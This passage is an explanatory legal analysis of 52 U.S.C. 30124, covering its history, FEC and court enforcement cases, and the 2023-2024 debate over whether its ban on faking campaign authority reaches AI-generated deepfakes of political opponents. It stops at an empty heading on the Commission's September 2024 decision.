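# The federal ban on fraudulent misrepresentation in campaigns (52 U.S.C. 30124) and its limits for AI deepfakes

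## What does the statute forbid, and why was it written?

Section 30124 of title 52 of the United States Code forbids falsely claiming to speak or act for a candidate or political party. Its title uses the term "campaign authority" for the right to speak or act on their behalf. Subsection (a), which Congress first passed in 1974, bars candidates for federal office and the people who work for them from falsely claiming to act for another candidate or a party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. Subsection (b), which Congress added in 2002, bars anyone from falsely claiming to act for a candidate or party in order to raise money.

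The section entered the debate over artificial intelligence in 2023, when the advocacy group Public Citizen petitioned the Federal Election Commission to apply subsection (a) to deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that show people saying or doing things they did not. Public Citizen's *Request for Rulemaking* relied on the existing text and did not call for a new law. The Commission replied in September 2024 with an interpretive rule, *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (Federal Register, 2024). An interpretive rule is published guidance on how an agency reads existing law. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the rule treats the section as applying whatever technology the impersonator uses. That reading leaves open what counts as impersonation, which depends on statutory wording that is mostly half a century old.

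### The Commission and its enforcement process

Section 30124 is part of the Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971 (FECA), the main US law on federal campaign finance. FECA covers "virtually all financial transactions" related to the election of a president, senator or representative, according to *Campaign Financing Crimes*, a legal reference text. The ban on impersonation in subsection (a) is unusual alongside FECA's contribution limits and spending reports because it can apply even when no money changes hands.

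The Federal Election Commission (FEC) administers FECA and enforces it in civil matters. The conference report *Federal Election Campaign Act Amendments of 1976* (U.S. House of Representatives, 1976) sets out the structure the Commission still has: six commissioners whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, no more than three of them from one party, and four votes for any significant enforcement step. One party's members therefore cannot take such a step alone. Vacancies make enforcement harder still. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Election Commission* (2018) recorded that only four seats were filled in April 2018, so every enforcement action needed a unanimous vote. With fewer than four members, as happened in 2025, the Commission has no quorum and cannot open investigations or impose penalties.

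A case usually starts with a complaint, which any person may file in writing and under oath. The Commission's staff give it a number as a Matter Under Review, or MUR, and the accused has 15 days to respond. The commissioners then vote on whether there is "reason to believe" that someone broke the law. If four agree, the Commission can investigate. The commissioners later vote on whether there is "probable cause," and if four find it, the Commission must try to negotiate a settlement, called a conciliation agreement, before it can sue in federal court. If the Commission dismisses a case, the complainant can ask a federal judge to review that decision. Part 111 of the Commission's regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Title 11*, sets out the detailed steps.

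Civil penalties have two tiers, one for ordinary violations and a higher one for "knowing and willful" violations, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Disclaimers, Fraudulent Solicitation, Civil Penalties, and Personal Use of Campaign Funds* (2002). Knowing and willful violations can also be crimes, which the Commission cannot prosecute but can refer to the Justice Department. Both civil and criminal cases have a five-year time limit, according to the Commission's *Legislative Recommendations 2005* (2005). Five years spans at least two federal elections, and a case that runs its full course will often end long after people have voted.

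### Subsection (a): posing as an opponent

The United States Code's *Fraudulent misrepresentation of campaign authority* (2021) gives the text of both subsections. The wording was the same as of March 2026.

Subsection (a) applies to a candidate for federal office or "an employee or agent of such a candidate." FECA defines a candidate as someone who seeks nomination or election to federal office (United States Code, 1994), so a person running for governor or mayor is not covered. An agent is a person authorized to act for the candidate, which excludes a supporter who acts alone. It also excludes outside groups, which are organizations such as super PACs that spend on elections but are neither a candidate's campaign nor a party committee, unless they are acting as a candidate's agent.

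The statute makes it illegal to "fraudulently misrepresent" oneself by claiming to speak, write or act in some other way "for or on behalf of" a different candidate, a party, or one of their employees or agents. It is equally illegal to make that false claim about a committee or organization that one controls. The lie has to be about who is speaking. A candidate might run an advertisement with a story about a rival's finances that the candidate knows is false. If the advertisement plainly comes from the candidate's own campaign, the candidate has not claimed to speak for the rival. Putting the same story in a press release on the rival's letterhead would make that claim. The dispute over deepfakes is largely about which of these two cases a fabricated video of an opponent resembles.

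FECA does not define "fraudulently." The word at least separates deceit from honest mistakes, such as a volunteer misunderstanding which campaign a flyer came from. In 2002, the Commission considered what else the word requires, and the question has since come before the courts.

The misrepresentation must also be "on a matter which is damaging" to the candidate or party whose authority the speaker has faked. A candidate who impersonated a rival to praise the rival would not violate subsection (a), unless the praise was a way of doing harm (for example, an endorsement from a hated figure). In the text, "damaging" describes the subject of the communication, and the text does not require proof that the rival lost votes or money.

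A second paragraph covers people who plan a violation without carrying it out themselves. It forbids willfully and knowingly joining a "plan, scheme, or design" to violate the first paragraph, or conspiring to join one. The opening words of subsection (a) limit both paragraphs to candidates, their employees and their agents, so the conspiracy clause doesn't reach consultants, donors or other helpers unless they are a candidate's employees or agents.

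### Subsection (b): posing as a fundraiser

Subsection (b) begins with "No person" instead of listing who is covered. In FECA, "person" includes organizations as well as individuals, so the subsection applies to super PACs, companies, lone swindlers and candidates.

The misrepresentation is nearly the same as in subsection (a). The person falsely claims to be speaking, writing or otherwise acting for a candidate or party, or for one of their employees or agents. But here the purpose must be "soliciting contributions or donations." A contribution in FECA is, roughly, something of value that a person gives to influence a federal election. "Donations" covers other gifts. Because a violation depends on purpose, a fake appeal can violate the clause even if it raises nothing.

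Subsection (b) does not require damage. A person who raises money under a candidate's name without permission breaks the law even if the message flatters the candidate, as fundraising appeals normally do. The subsection also has its own conspiracy clause, which applies to anyone who willfully and knowingly joins the scheme.

| | Subsection (a) | Subsection (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must obey it | Federal candidates, their employees and their agents | Any person |
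| Must the matter be damaging to the impersonated candidate or party? | Yes | No |
| Must the purpose be to ask for money? | No | Yes |

### From the criminal code to campaign finance law

President Gerald Ford signed the original ban on October 15, 1974, two months after Richard Nixon resigned over Watergate. It was part of a large package that limited contributions and spending, set up public financing for presidential campaigns and created the FEC. Section 101 of the *Federal Election Campaign Act Amendments of 1974* added the ban to the criminal code as section 617 of title 18. Violations were punishable by a fine of up to $25,000, up to one year in prison, or both. Apart from that penalty and the opening word "Whoever," the text was nearly identical to the current subsection (a).

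According to the conference report, U.S. Senate's *Federal Election Campaign Act Amendments of 1974* (1974), the ban on misrepresenting campaign authority came from the Senate bill, and the House version had no such ban. The Senate bill set the punishment at a $50,000 fine, five years in prison, or both. The conferees kept the ban with a much lighter penalty. They dropped the Senate's proposed federal crimes of voting fraud and of releasing presidential results too early on election day.

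The conference report describes the provision's terms but does little to explain its purpose. The papers that the White House released at the signing offer a better clue. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (1974), Ford said that the act "outlaws campaign dirty tricks." The accompanying fact sheet lists the act's main provisions, and the only one that fits that description is the rule against candidates and their employees misrepresenting themselves as acting for another candidate. By then, "dirty tricks" was the common name for the sabotage that Nixon's operatives had carried out against Democratic contenders in the 1972 campaign, which included forging letters on a rival's stationery.

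This is thin evidence of what Congress intended, since it is one phrase from a president in a statement otherwise about big money in politics. Still, it fits the text well, because people inside a campaign carried out the tricks in question, and the ban covers people inside campaigns. The Justice Department's manual on election crimes still uses the label, discussing section 30124 under the heading "Campaign Dirty Tricks."

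The ban stayed in the criminal code for less than two years. In January 1976, the Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* that the method of appointing FEC members was unconstitutional because congressional leaders chose four of the six voting members. Congress rebuilt the agency that spring and, in the same act, moved several campaign crimes into FECA. It repealed section 617 on May 11, 1976, and OpenJurist's *612 to 617. Repealed* lists section 441h of title 2 as the ban's new location.

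The move added civil enforcement to a ban that only prosecutors had enforced under section 617. The 1976 amendments gave the Commission "exclusive primary jurisdiction" over civil enforcement of FECA, so a misrepresentation that no prosecutor would pursue could now lead to an FEC complaint and a civil penalty. But civil enforcement required the votes of four commissioners. Section 441h later became section 30124 when the editors of the United States Code gathered election laws into a new title 52. The renumbering did not change enforcement, and older cases and FEC documents use the old number for the same law.

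### The gap that Congress filled in 2002

For a quarter of a century, the ban had only what is now subsection (a). During that time, people with no connection to a campaign raised money by claiming to act for a candidate or party, and candidates complained to the FEC that money meant for them was going elsewhere. The Commission said in its 2002 rulemaking that it was "unable to take action" in these matters because the law bound only candidates and their employees and agents.

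The Federal Election Commission's annual reports for 1997 through 2000 all recommended that Congress ban anyone from misrepresenting a candidate or party in solicitations. Congress did so in section 309 of the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002 (BCRA), the law best known for restricting unlimited "soft money" donations to parties. Section 309 turned the existing text into subsection (a) and added the ban as subsection (b), effective November 6, 2002, the day after that year's midterm elections.

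Congress extended the law to "any person" for fundraising only and did not change the list of people subsection (a) binds. A person outside any campaign who impersonates a candidate to spread a damaging message, and does not ask for money, therefore violates neither subsection.

The Commission had asked for a remedy for fundraising fraud, and Congress supplied one. This doesn't show that Congress considered and rejected a wider ban on damaging impersonation. But the amendment makes it hard to argue that subsection (a) was always meant to cover outsiders. If it had been, the Commission would already have had some power over the impostors it complained about, at least where their appeals damaged a candidate. The drafters of 2002 also plainly knew how to write a ban that covered everyone.

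### The Commission's 2002 explanation

The FEC carried out the change with a regulation, section 110.16 of title 11 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Its text, available in FindLaw's *Prohibitions on fraudulent misrepresentations*, follows the statute almost word for word. The explanation that the Commission published with it on December 13, 2002 (67 Fed. Reg. 76962) is more useful, though it takes up only about a page of a much longer notice on campaign rules. The Commission received 13 comments on the whole package and only one on the fraud provisions, from a supporter.

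The explanation gives one example of a violation of subsection (a), in which a candidate sends out letters containing statements that damage an opponent and fraudulently attributes the letters to that opponent. A forged letter is the clearest case the statute covers, because it makes readers believe the opponent wrote it.

The Commission read "damaging" broadly, to include actions and communications "intended to suppress votes" for the candidate or party that the speaker impersonates. On this reading, a message can be damaging even if it contains nothing unflattering. A notice in a rival's name that sent the rival's supporters to the wrong polling place would presumably qualify. The Commission added that a violation does not depend on whether the impersonated candidate loses. It said that harm "is presumed from the nature of the communication" and that nobody has to prove a financial loss.

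The Commission also distinguished the statute from ordinary civil fraud. Someone who sues over a fraudulent misrepresentation normally has to show justifiable reliance, meaning that the victim reasonably believed the lie and acted on it, and a resulting loss. The Commission concluded that the statute, then numbered section 441h, requires neither. It cited *Neder v. United States*, a 1999 Supreme Court decision which found that federal statutes against schemes to defraud do not require proof of reliance or damages. It also argued from the text of subsection (a) that if the law already required proof of damage, the words "on a matter which is damaging" would be superfluous.

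These arguments fit some parts of the section better than others. *Neder* concerned schemes, and the Commission cited it for the two conspiracy clauses, which use the word "scheme." The point about superfluous words works only for subsection (a), since subsection (b) does not mention damage. For the main ban in subsection (b), the Commission had only its more general argument that FECA exists to prevent campaign finance abuses and creates no right to sue for fraud. That is a sensible reading of a law about deceptive fundraising, but none of it is in the regulation itself. A respondent who disputes the Commission's view of "damaging" or "fraudulently" is therefore disputing an agency's explanation, and a court can interpret the statute for itself.

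## How have the FEC and the courts applied it?

Courts have rarely interpreted section 30124, so most guidance on its meaning comes from the FEC's enforcement files. In those cases, the Commission and its lawyers have asked whether a communication misrepresented who was behind it, not whether its content was true. Respondents therefore usually defend themselves by pointing to the disclaimer, the notice that says who paid for a communication and whether a candidate authorized it. In several cases, the main issue was a disclaimer that was hard to find or inconsistent with the text around it.

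### Attacks in an opponent's name

A few days before the 1992 election, voters in Idaho's 1st congressional district received a postcard written as if from their Democratic congressman, Larry LaRocco. The National Republican Congressional Committee had produced and mailed it with the approval of his opponent, Rachel Gilbert. The card had a photograph of a white limousine outside the Capitol, began "Dear Supporter" and ended with LaRocco's name in large print. The text, written in his voice, explained that he had voted to borrow another $400 billion and promised that he would think of voters while having lunch with his favorite lobbyist. In its complaint, LaRocco for Congress (1992) called the card "a fabrication and forgery."

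The Commission's lawyers agreed, in what became MUR 3690, that the Republicans had represented themselves as their opponent. But they reasoned that fraud requires an intent to deceive, and the senders seemed to want "to expose themselves as the source," since the return address, the postal permit and a disclaimer on the back all identified the card's real source. In July 1993, the commissioners voted 6–0 that there was no reason to believe anyone had violated the fraud ban. The disclaimer was upside down and in tiny print, and the commissioners voted 4–2 that there was reason to believe it broke the separate rules on disclaimers, but they took no further action.

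The Republicans also argued that nobody disputed the card's figures, and LaRocco had told reporters he would not quibble with them. The Commission's analysis mentions this argument but does not rely on it. Part of the reasoning is now out of date, because the lawyers used a dictionary definition of fraud that included the victim's justified reliance on the lie, an element the Commission's 2002 explanation rejected. An intent to deceive is still required.

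The Commission reached a different result in MUR 5089, over an August 2000 letter. The campaign of Gloria Matta Tuchman, a Republican running against Representative Loretta Sanchez in Orange County, California, mailed it under the name "Orange County Democrats." The three people who signed it said they were "shocked and outraged" that Sanchez planned a fundraiser at the Playboy Mansion. The letter then invited readers to consider Matta Tuchman. According to the FEC's *First General Counsel's Report*, the disclaimer naming her campaign was in small letters on the back flap of the envelope.

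The Commission's lawyers recommended finding no violation because the disclaimer revealed the source. Four commissioners, including Weintraub and McDonald, disagreed in a 2004 *Statement of Reasons*. They accepted that an effective disclaimer usually rules out an intent to deceive, but thought a typical reader would probably overlook this one. They described the Idaho postcard as obvious satire with the true sender's name in plain view. Their reasoning did not depend on whether the criticism of Sanchez was fair, and it did not matter that the real local party had a slightly different name.

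The FEC's *MUR #5089* records a 4–2 vote to find reason to believe a violation had occurred, followed by a 6–0 vote to take no further action, so there was no penalty. The four commissioners who voted for the finding said they did not pursue the case because it was old, the respondents had apparently left federal politics, and some people may have thought that earlier decisions protected anyone who used a disclaimer. They warned campaigns that future violations would be a top enforcement priority.

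The Commission did get a settlement in MUR 4919, which involved a similar trick. In 1998, a mailing and a telephone script aimed at Representative Ellen Tauscher, a California Democrat, used the name "East Bay Democratic Committee." The FBI could not find out who was responsible, according to a report by the FEC's lawyers, and federal prosecutors dropped the matter. The Commission continued its own investigation and reached a conciliation agreement with Adrian Plesha in March 2004, more than five years after the election. The FEC (2010) later cited the agreement in a court filing.

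In both California cases, the senders posed as members of the target's own party. MUR 6578 involved a website that attacked a candidate without claiming to come from him. News & Review's *Web of deceit* reported that the site questioned the professional background of Sam Aanestad, an oral surgeon, during the 2012 race for California's 1st congressional district. Aanestad blamed Doug LaMalfa, a fellow Republican, and his side alleged in a Lassen County Times story (2012) that LaMalfa's campaign manager had built the site and falsely attributed it to another candidate in the race.

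The Commission concluded in 2014 that the site fell outside subsection (a) because nothing on it suggested that Aanestad was the source. *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey*, a 2024 review of the precedents, quotes the key sentence: the site "would have had to misrepresent that its source was Aanestad." On that reading, a campaign that poses as one rival to hurt another violates subsection (a) only if the message also damages the rival it poses as.

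The Commission has also enforced the limit on who can violate subsection (a). It found no violation in MUR 5886 (2007), which concerned a group called Democratic Voters Choice, or in MUR 6427 (2012), which concerned Billy Long's congressional campaign. In both decisions, the Commission restated the statutory limit and read it literally.

Cooksey, a Republican who chaired the Commission in 2024, concluded from the cases that communications that distort or even fabricate an opponent's statements generally do not violate the law if they carry a proper disclaimer. That fairly describes the results so far, but there have been few of them. His main example of fabricated statements is the Idaho postcard, a joke that identified its sender three times.

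### Raising money in a party's name

The main court decision applying section 30124 concerns subsection (b). Jody Novacek ran the Republican Victory Committee, which was not part of the Republican Party and raised nearly $50,000 by telephone and mail around the 2004 election. Novacek (2010), in *Appellants' Response to Appellee's Motion for Summary Affirmance*, acknowledged writing the two phone scripts and the mailing, all of which used the term "Republican Party."

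The FEC sued, and in April 2010 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas granted it summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) in a *Memorandum Opinion and Order*. According to the FEC's summary, the court found that Novacek and the committee had knowingly and willfully violated the law, and that two companies had knowingly and willfully joined the scheme. The court held that a solicitation does not have to contain an outright lie to be fraudulent. It is enough that the appeal was "reasonably calculated to deceive" someone of "ordinary prudence and comprehension." That standard comes from cases on mail fraud, a much broader crime.

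On appeal, the FEC (2010) described the offense as misrepresenting "the source of the solicitation." Novacek's defense was that her group was part of the Republican Party and entitled to use the name. If that had been true, she would not have falsely claimed the party's authority, regardless of what happened to the money.

### Commissioner Goodman's four-part test

In a February 2018 policy statement, Lee Goodman, a Republican commissioner, tried to turn these decisions into a clearer test (attached to a defense lawyer's letter to the Commission; Centrich, 2018). He called the Commission's approach "long on ambiguity and short on discipline." He worried that a vague ban would deter legitimate groups from raising money, since many use candidates' names, photographs and similar red, white and blue logos.

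The statement was mainly about subsection (b), but it drew on cases under both subsections. Public Citizen's *Comment to FEC* later organized it into four factors to apply it to deepfakes. These factors differ somewhat from Goodman's own headings.

The first requirement is that the speaker falsely claim to be, or to act for, a candidate or party. Goodman stressed that other lies do not count. For example, the Commission found no violation when a group called CAPE PAC asked people to help it re-elect Representative Allen West (MUR 6641). Goodman pointed out that the group had referred to West in the third person and had not pretended to be him.

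Disclaimers also matter. Goodman argued that an accurate one creates a "strong presumption" against a violation. Without one, implied claims can be enough to support a finding of misrepresentation. In MUR 5951, a group called Californians for Change solicited money without proper disclaimers, and the Commission found that its implied claims, taken together, had probably led reasonable people to think it was acting for Barack Obama. A false disclaimer is stronger evidence of a violation than a missing one. In 2004, websites and emails imitating John Kerry's presidential campaign carried a statement that his campaign had paid for them, and the Commission treated that statement as enough to find reason to believe a violation had occurred.

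Believability is the factor that draws most on Public Citizen. Goodman did not give it its own heading, but he quoted the *Novacek* standard of a person of "ordinary prudence and comprehension." He also insisted on an objective test, so that a speaker's liability would not depend on how particular listeners understood a message.

Finally, the speaker must intend to deceive. Direct proof of intent is rare, so the Commission infers it from conduct. The evidence Goodman lists includes whether a group registered with the Commission and filed its reports, made other false statements about its identity, and knew that donors were confused. Novacek knew, because people had sent her checks made out to the Republican National Committee or to George W. Bush's campaign. In Goodman's view, an inference of fraud must also be more reasonable than any innocent explanation.

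Goodman accepted that, under this test, an "explicit misrepresentation" in the text can override an accurate disclaimer. For example, a page whose main text says it is a candidate's official campaign site would make a false claim of identity even if a footer named the real sponsor. A candidate's photograph or a slogan such as "Stand with Hillary" would not be explicit enough.

Goodman's example was the Orange County letter, where he thought the false letterhead had overridden the disclaimer on the envelope. The four commissioners who decided that case instead reasoned that readers were unlikely to notice the disclaimer. The case therefore does not show how they would have ruled if the disclaimer had been prominent.

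The test is also not a Commission rule. Goodman wrote that he had set out "my view" because the Commission had no clear policy. The FEC's *Lee E. Goodman* page lists the statement as his own and dates it February 16, 2018, nine days after his resignation letter. Later commissioners can cite it as a summary of the precedents, but it does not bind them.

### The disclaimer defense in the HC4President case

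Two months later, the Commission considered HC4President, a group with a misleading name but an accurate disclaimer. Kyle Prall had registered it in January 2016 as a committee supporting Hillary Clinton. Its website was titled "Hillary Clinton for President - Committee to Elect Hillary Clinton" and displayed a video from her official campaign. The words "Donation to Hillary Clinton Campaign" appeared at the top of its PayPal page. A footer in small white type stated that the hc4president Committee had paid for the site and that no candidate had authorized it.

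In April 2018, the commissioners voted 4–0 to find reason to believe that HC4President and Prall had violated subsection (b), according to the FEC's *MUR #7011*, which the Commission handled together with MUR 7092. The FEC (2018) concluded that the "mere presence of disclaimers" did not settle the matter when the group had falsely called itself the committee to elect Clinton, though it did not fault the disclaimer itself. This case is a better example of false text overriding an accurate disclaimer than the Orange County letter, but a finding of reason to believe only opens an investigation.

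Centrich, who represented HC4President, replied that the Commission was ignoring its own guidance, meaning Goodman's statement. He argued that the group was a committee and wanted to elect Clinton, that PayPal had added the words about her campaign, and that Google had written a search advertisement reading "Donate to Hillary Clinton." He also cited *Pursuing America's Greatness v. FEC*, a 2016 decision in which a federal appeals court blocked the Commission from enforcing a limit on using candidates' names. The court had pointed to disclaimers as a way to prevent confusion.

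Some of this was reasonable, since "committee to elect" can describe a group of supporters as well as an official campaign, and the appeals court's concern about political speech was real. But according to the FEC's *Second General Counsel's Report* on the investigation, Prall had set up committees for four rival presidential candidates. Three of the committees raised $548,428 from more than 400 donors and spent less than $5,100 on political causes, while more than $200,000 benefited Prall. Some donors believed they were giving directly to their candidate.

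The case also shows a weakness in Goodman's list of evidence. Prall had registered the committees and filed regular reports, which would have counted in his favor. He later admitted registering them to further the fraud, and the reports contained false entries.

The Commission never imposed a penalty. Federal prosecutors indicted Prall in January 2019, and he pleaded guilty to mail fraud. A judge sentenced him to three years in prison and ordered him to repay $546,118. The Commission's lawyers concluded that he had violated subsection (b) but recommended closing the case because the criminal sentence had already stopped the scheme and provided for repayment. The commissioners agreed, 4–0, in June 2020. A Commission attorney's letter admonishing HC4President and Prall for "apparent violations" is dated July 22, 2022, more than six years after the first complaint (Peña-Wallace, 2022).

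### Money raised under a true name

Before pleading guilty, Prall argued that prosecutors could not charge him under general fraud laws because section 30124 specifically governed fraudulent political fundraising. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas rejected this argument in *United States v. Prall* (2019). The section "governs fraudulent misrepresentation of campaign authority," the judge wrote, and prosecutors could not have used it for the conduct alleged in the indictment.

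The Commission had found reason to believe that Prall violated the same section, but its case rested on a different allegation. The indictment alleged that Prall had lied about how he would spend the money, for instance by promising to train volunteers. The Commission's case was that he had presented his websites as those of official campaigns, and the judge did not rule on that allegation.

The distinction comes from the wording of subsection (b), which covers only false claims of authority. A political committee that solicits money under its own name, promises to spend it on a candidate and then spends it on hotels has deceived its donors, but not about who was asking. In 2021, two commissioners wrote in MUR 7140, which concerned Americans for Sensible Solutions PAC, that a violation requires a lie about "identity or agency," and that a lie about how the group will use the money is not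 enough.

In 2016, the Commission unanimously recommended that Congress consider extending section 30124 to lies about how a group will use the money it raises, but Congress has not changed the section. Prosecutors can still bring mail and wire fraud charges in these cases, as they did against Prall.

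## Does a deepfake of an opponent count as speaking on the opponent's behalf?

A realistic fake video of an opponent deceives people about what the opponent said. Subsection (a) more narrowly forbids pretending to speak or act for the opponent. Public Citizen argued that a convincing deepfake does both. The FEC considered this argument for more than a year and closed the matter in September 2024 without accepting or rejecting it.

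### Two petitions

Public Citizen filed its first petition in May 2023. The commissioners only had to decide whether to publish it and invite comments, a step they rarely refuse. They split 3–3 on June 22, and the FEC (2023) announced that the proposal had not received the required four votes. Gersony (2023), in *FEC says it doesn't have authority to regulate AI content*, reported that the vote followed party lines. However, one Democrat and one Republican both expressed doubts about the Commission's authority.

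The Republicans objected that the petition had not identified the regulation to be changed. One of them, Allen Dickerson, also said that the Commission could not regulate such ads unless Congress gave it the power, according to Roll Call's *Group pushing FEC on deepfake ads submitting new petition* (2023).

In its *Second Submission* (July 13, 2023), Public Citizen responded to both objections by naming the regulation, section 110.16(a), and defending the Commission's authority to act. It asked for a rule stating that the ban applies when candidates or their agents "fraudulently misrepresent other candidates or political parties" using deliberately false AI-generated content. The rule would exempt content with a clear notice that AI generated it and that it does not show real events.

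On August 10, the commissioners voted unanimously to seek public comments on the petition, as Inside Political Law's *FEC seeks comment on AI petition after earlier deadlock* (2023) reported and Cooksey later confirmed. The vote did not mean that they agreed with the petition. The Commission received more than 2,000 comments. The Democratic National Committee endorsed the petition, according to Carr (2024), a Republican member of the Federal Communications Commission. The Republican National Committee (RNC) opposed it.

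### Public Citizen's argument

Much of the argument depends on the word "for" in the statute's phrase "for or on behalf of." According to Public Citizen, a candidate who fabricates a rival's words is speaking "for" the rival, and doing so to cause harm. In its petition, the group distinguished this from describing how an opponent might speak or behave, which is normal in attack ads. A deepfake is meant to convince viewers that the opponent really said or did what it shows.

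In an October 2023 comment, Public Citizen (2023) applied the four factors it had drawn from Commissioner Goodman's policy statement. It argued that the first factor, a false claim about the speaker's identity, "practically defines what a deepfake is." The opponent appears to be speaking, but the real speaker is the campaign that made the video.

The second factor, the disclaimer, was harder for Public Citizen because Goodman thought that an accurate one normally defeats a claim of misrepresentation. Public Citizen's comment gave the example of a candidate, Jones, who claims in a leaflet that his opponent, Smith, believes the sun revolves around the earth. With Jones's name on the leaflet, readers know who is making the claim, and Smith can explain what he really thinks. But if Jones posts a deepfake of Smith saying it, viewers who see Jones's name learn only who posted the video and may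 still believe that Smith said it. Public Citizen concluded that a disclaimer does not cure this deception but an AI disclosure would.

Public Citizen argued that the public could no longer tell many fake images and audio clips from real ones, and that fake video was almost as hard to detect. It also wanted the Commission to presume that anyone using a deceptive deepfake intends to deceive. A candidate could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that he had taken reasonable care and forwarded a clip without knowing it was fake.

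That last step goes further than Goodman did, because it would leave it to the candidate to supply the innocent explanation. But this matters little when a campaign made the deepfake itself, since it can hardly claim it didn't know.

Public Citizen accepted that some uses of AI in ads would be legal, including parody, which would be exempt because it does not aim to fool anyone. The group also acknowledged that its rule would not cover outside groups, but still thought it worthwhile because candidates were already using deepfakes. Its main example was Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign, which had shared AI-generated images of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the former government infectious disease official.

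### Faked authority or faked content?

The RNC used the same images to argue the opposite. According to The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024), it contended that the statute bans impersonation, not deception in general. On this view, the DeSantis campaign did not violate the law by using images of a hug that never happened, because it had not pretended to be Trump or to act on his campaign's behalf.

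Cooksey agreed in his September 2024 statement. He described section 30124 as two narrow bans on faking campaign authority, which give the Commission no general power over fraud in campaign ads. In his view, a deepfake that shows an opponent saying something he never said is "more akin to defamation," which is a matter for state courts. Commissioner Trey Trainor, another Republican, made a similar point in *Artificial intelligence is free speech, let's treat it that way* (Washington Examiner, 2024), comparing deceptive ads to false statements about a candidate's voting record, which FECA does not prohibit.

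The best argument that a deepfake of an opponent doesn't count comes from the wording of the statute. A candidate violates subsection (a) by misrepresenting "himself," or a committee or organization under his control, as speaking or acting for someone else. Public Citizen's proposed rule instead referred to candidates who misrepresent "other candidates." That wording fits deepfakes naturally, but it changes who is being misrepresented. Trump doesn't speak in the Trump images, so Public Citizen also has to argue that making a picture of him doing something amounts to "acting for" him.

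Public Citizen's reading is still possible. "For" can mean "in place of" as well as "with the authority of," and the statute uses both "for" and "on behalf of," which might suggest they differ in meaning. The Idaho postcard of 1992 also supports Public Citizen more than Cooksey's account implies. The Commission's lawyers accepted that its senders had represented themselves as Larry LaRocco, but cleared them for lack of an intent to deceive. A realistic deepfake might show that intent, although it would mislead voters about who spoke in the video rather than who sent it.

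Cooksey also cited bills in Congress that would have explicitly given the Commission power over deceptive AI ads, as evidence that it lacked that power. The bills are weak evidence, since legislators often propose bills to settle a doubtful point or to extend a law that already covers part of a problem.

He was right that the Commission had little experience with AI, but another of his practical arguments was weaker. He cited the petition's concession that careful viewers could still spot flaws in deepfakes. Public Citizen made that concession in July 2023, and by October it was arguing that many fake images and audio clips were indistinguishable from real ones even on close inspection.

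### One fake clip used in three ways

Suppose Jones and Smith are running for the same House seat. Jones's campaign makes a realistic video in which Smith promises to cut Social Security, a promise Smith has never made. The promise would lose Smith votes, so the matter is damaging. Whether Jones has broken the law may then depend on how his campaign uses the video.

Jones's campaign might run a television ad with a deepfake of his opponent, Smith, making a promise. The ad has a proper disclaimer, in which Jones says he approved the message. On Cooksey's reading of the statute, the ad is generally legal because viewers know it comes from Jones. Public Citizen reads the statute as banning the ad because viewers still think Smith made the promise.

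The ad differs somewhat from the forged letter in the Commission's 2002 explanation. It is more like a leaflet in which Jones, under his own name, reprints a letter he forged in Smith's name. Readers know who sent the leaflet but are wrong about who wrote the letter. The Commission's example might cover this, since the Commission did not specify whether the candidate who sends the letters hides his role. But the Commission gave it as an example of falsely claiming a campaign's authority, and Jones has not claimed any authority from Smith. Cooksey's reading is more natural here, though the older cases he relied on did not involve a realistic recording of something that never happened.

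Jones's campaign could instead post the clip without a label, on an account that uses Smith's name and logo. This is illegal on either reading because Jones's campaign is posing as Smith's, just as if it had forged a letter from Smith. The deepfake makes the lie more convincing, but a typed message announcing the same promise on that account would also be illegal.

Cooksey and Public Citizen would disagree again if the campaign posted the clip from an anonymous account with no apparent link to Smith. Cooksey would probably find no violation, as the Commission did with the website attacking Sam Aanestad. Public Citizen would answer that the clip itself presents Smith as the speaker.

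Finally, the campaign might call voters using a clone of Smith's voice that introduces itself as Smith and makes the promise. This is the closest match to the forged letter, because the voice identifies the supposed speaker as a signature would, and listeners have little else to judge by. Both readings would make the call illegal. If it ended with a disclaimer naming Jones's campaign, the Commission would have to ask whether listeners were likely to notice it, as it did with the small print on the Orange County envelope. Public Citizen would also want an AI disclosure. If a narrator from Jones's campaign introduced the voice as a recording of Smith, the call would raise the same problem as the television ad.

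### The First Amendment dispute

Cooksey argued that a rule against deceptive AI ads would restrict political speech based on its content. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, which requires a restriction to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. He expected the rule to fail because less restrictive options, such as disclosure, were available. He also argued that AI could help democracy by letting people without much money produce good campaign material.

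Public Citizen replied that the First Amendment does not protect fraud, relying on *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates*, a 2003 Supreme Court decision about professional fundraisers accused of misleading donors. It distinguished *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Court struck down a law against lying about military honors. Four justices in *Alvarez* rejected the view that false statements are generally unprotected, and wrote that the usual remedy for false speech is true speech.

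Public Citizen argues that deepfakes are different because true speech works poorly against them. Candidates can answer a misquotation by explaining what they really believe, but they can only deny a convincing deepfake. Voters must then weigh a denial that looks self-interested against what they have seen and heard themselves.

Cooksey's point about disclosure is less persuasive against the rule Public Citizen requested. That rule would have let a campaign run any deepfake with a clear AI disclosure, so it already contained much of the less restrictive option he had in mind. It would still have forced campaigns to add words to their ads, but the Supreme Court upheld disclaimer requirements for election ads in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), which both sides cited.

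Public Citizen's argument has a different weakness because it assumes the answer to the statutory question. If a deepfake fraudulently misrepresents who is speaking, there is a good case that the Constitution does not protect it. But an ad that is honest about its source and false about the opponent looks more like the ordinary false speech in *Alvarez*. The fraud in *Telemarketing Associates* also involved getting people's money, and deceiving people to get their votes is not obviously the same.

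The Institute for Free Speech, an advocacy group that opposes many campaign finance restrictions, also argued that the Commission would need too much context to decide whether the picture of Trump hugging Fauci was intentionally damaging, according to The Regulatory Review. A hug isn't insulting in itself, and the picture hurts Trump only with voters who dislike Fauci. The institute added that uncertainty about what counts as parody could discourage legitimate speech. That is a real concern, though the statute already requires the Commission to decide what is damaging when someone forges a letter.

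### The decision of September 2024

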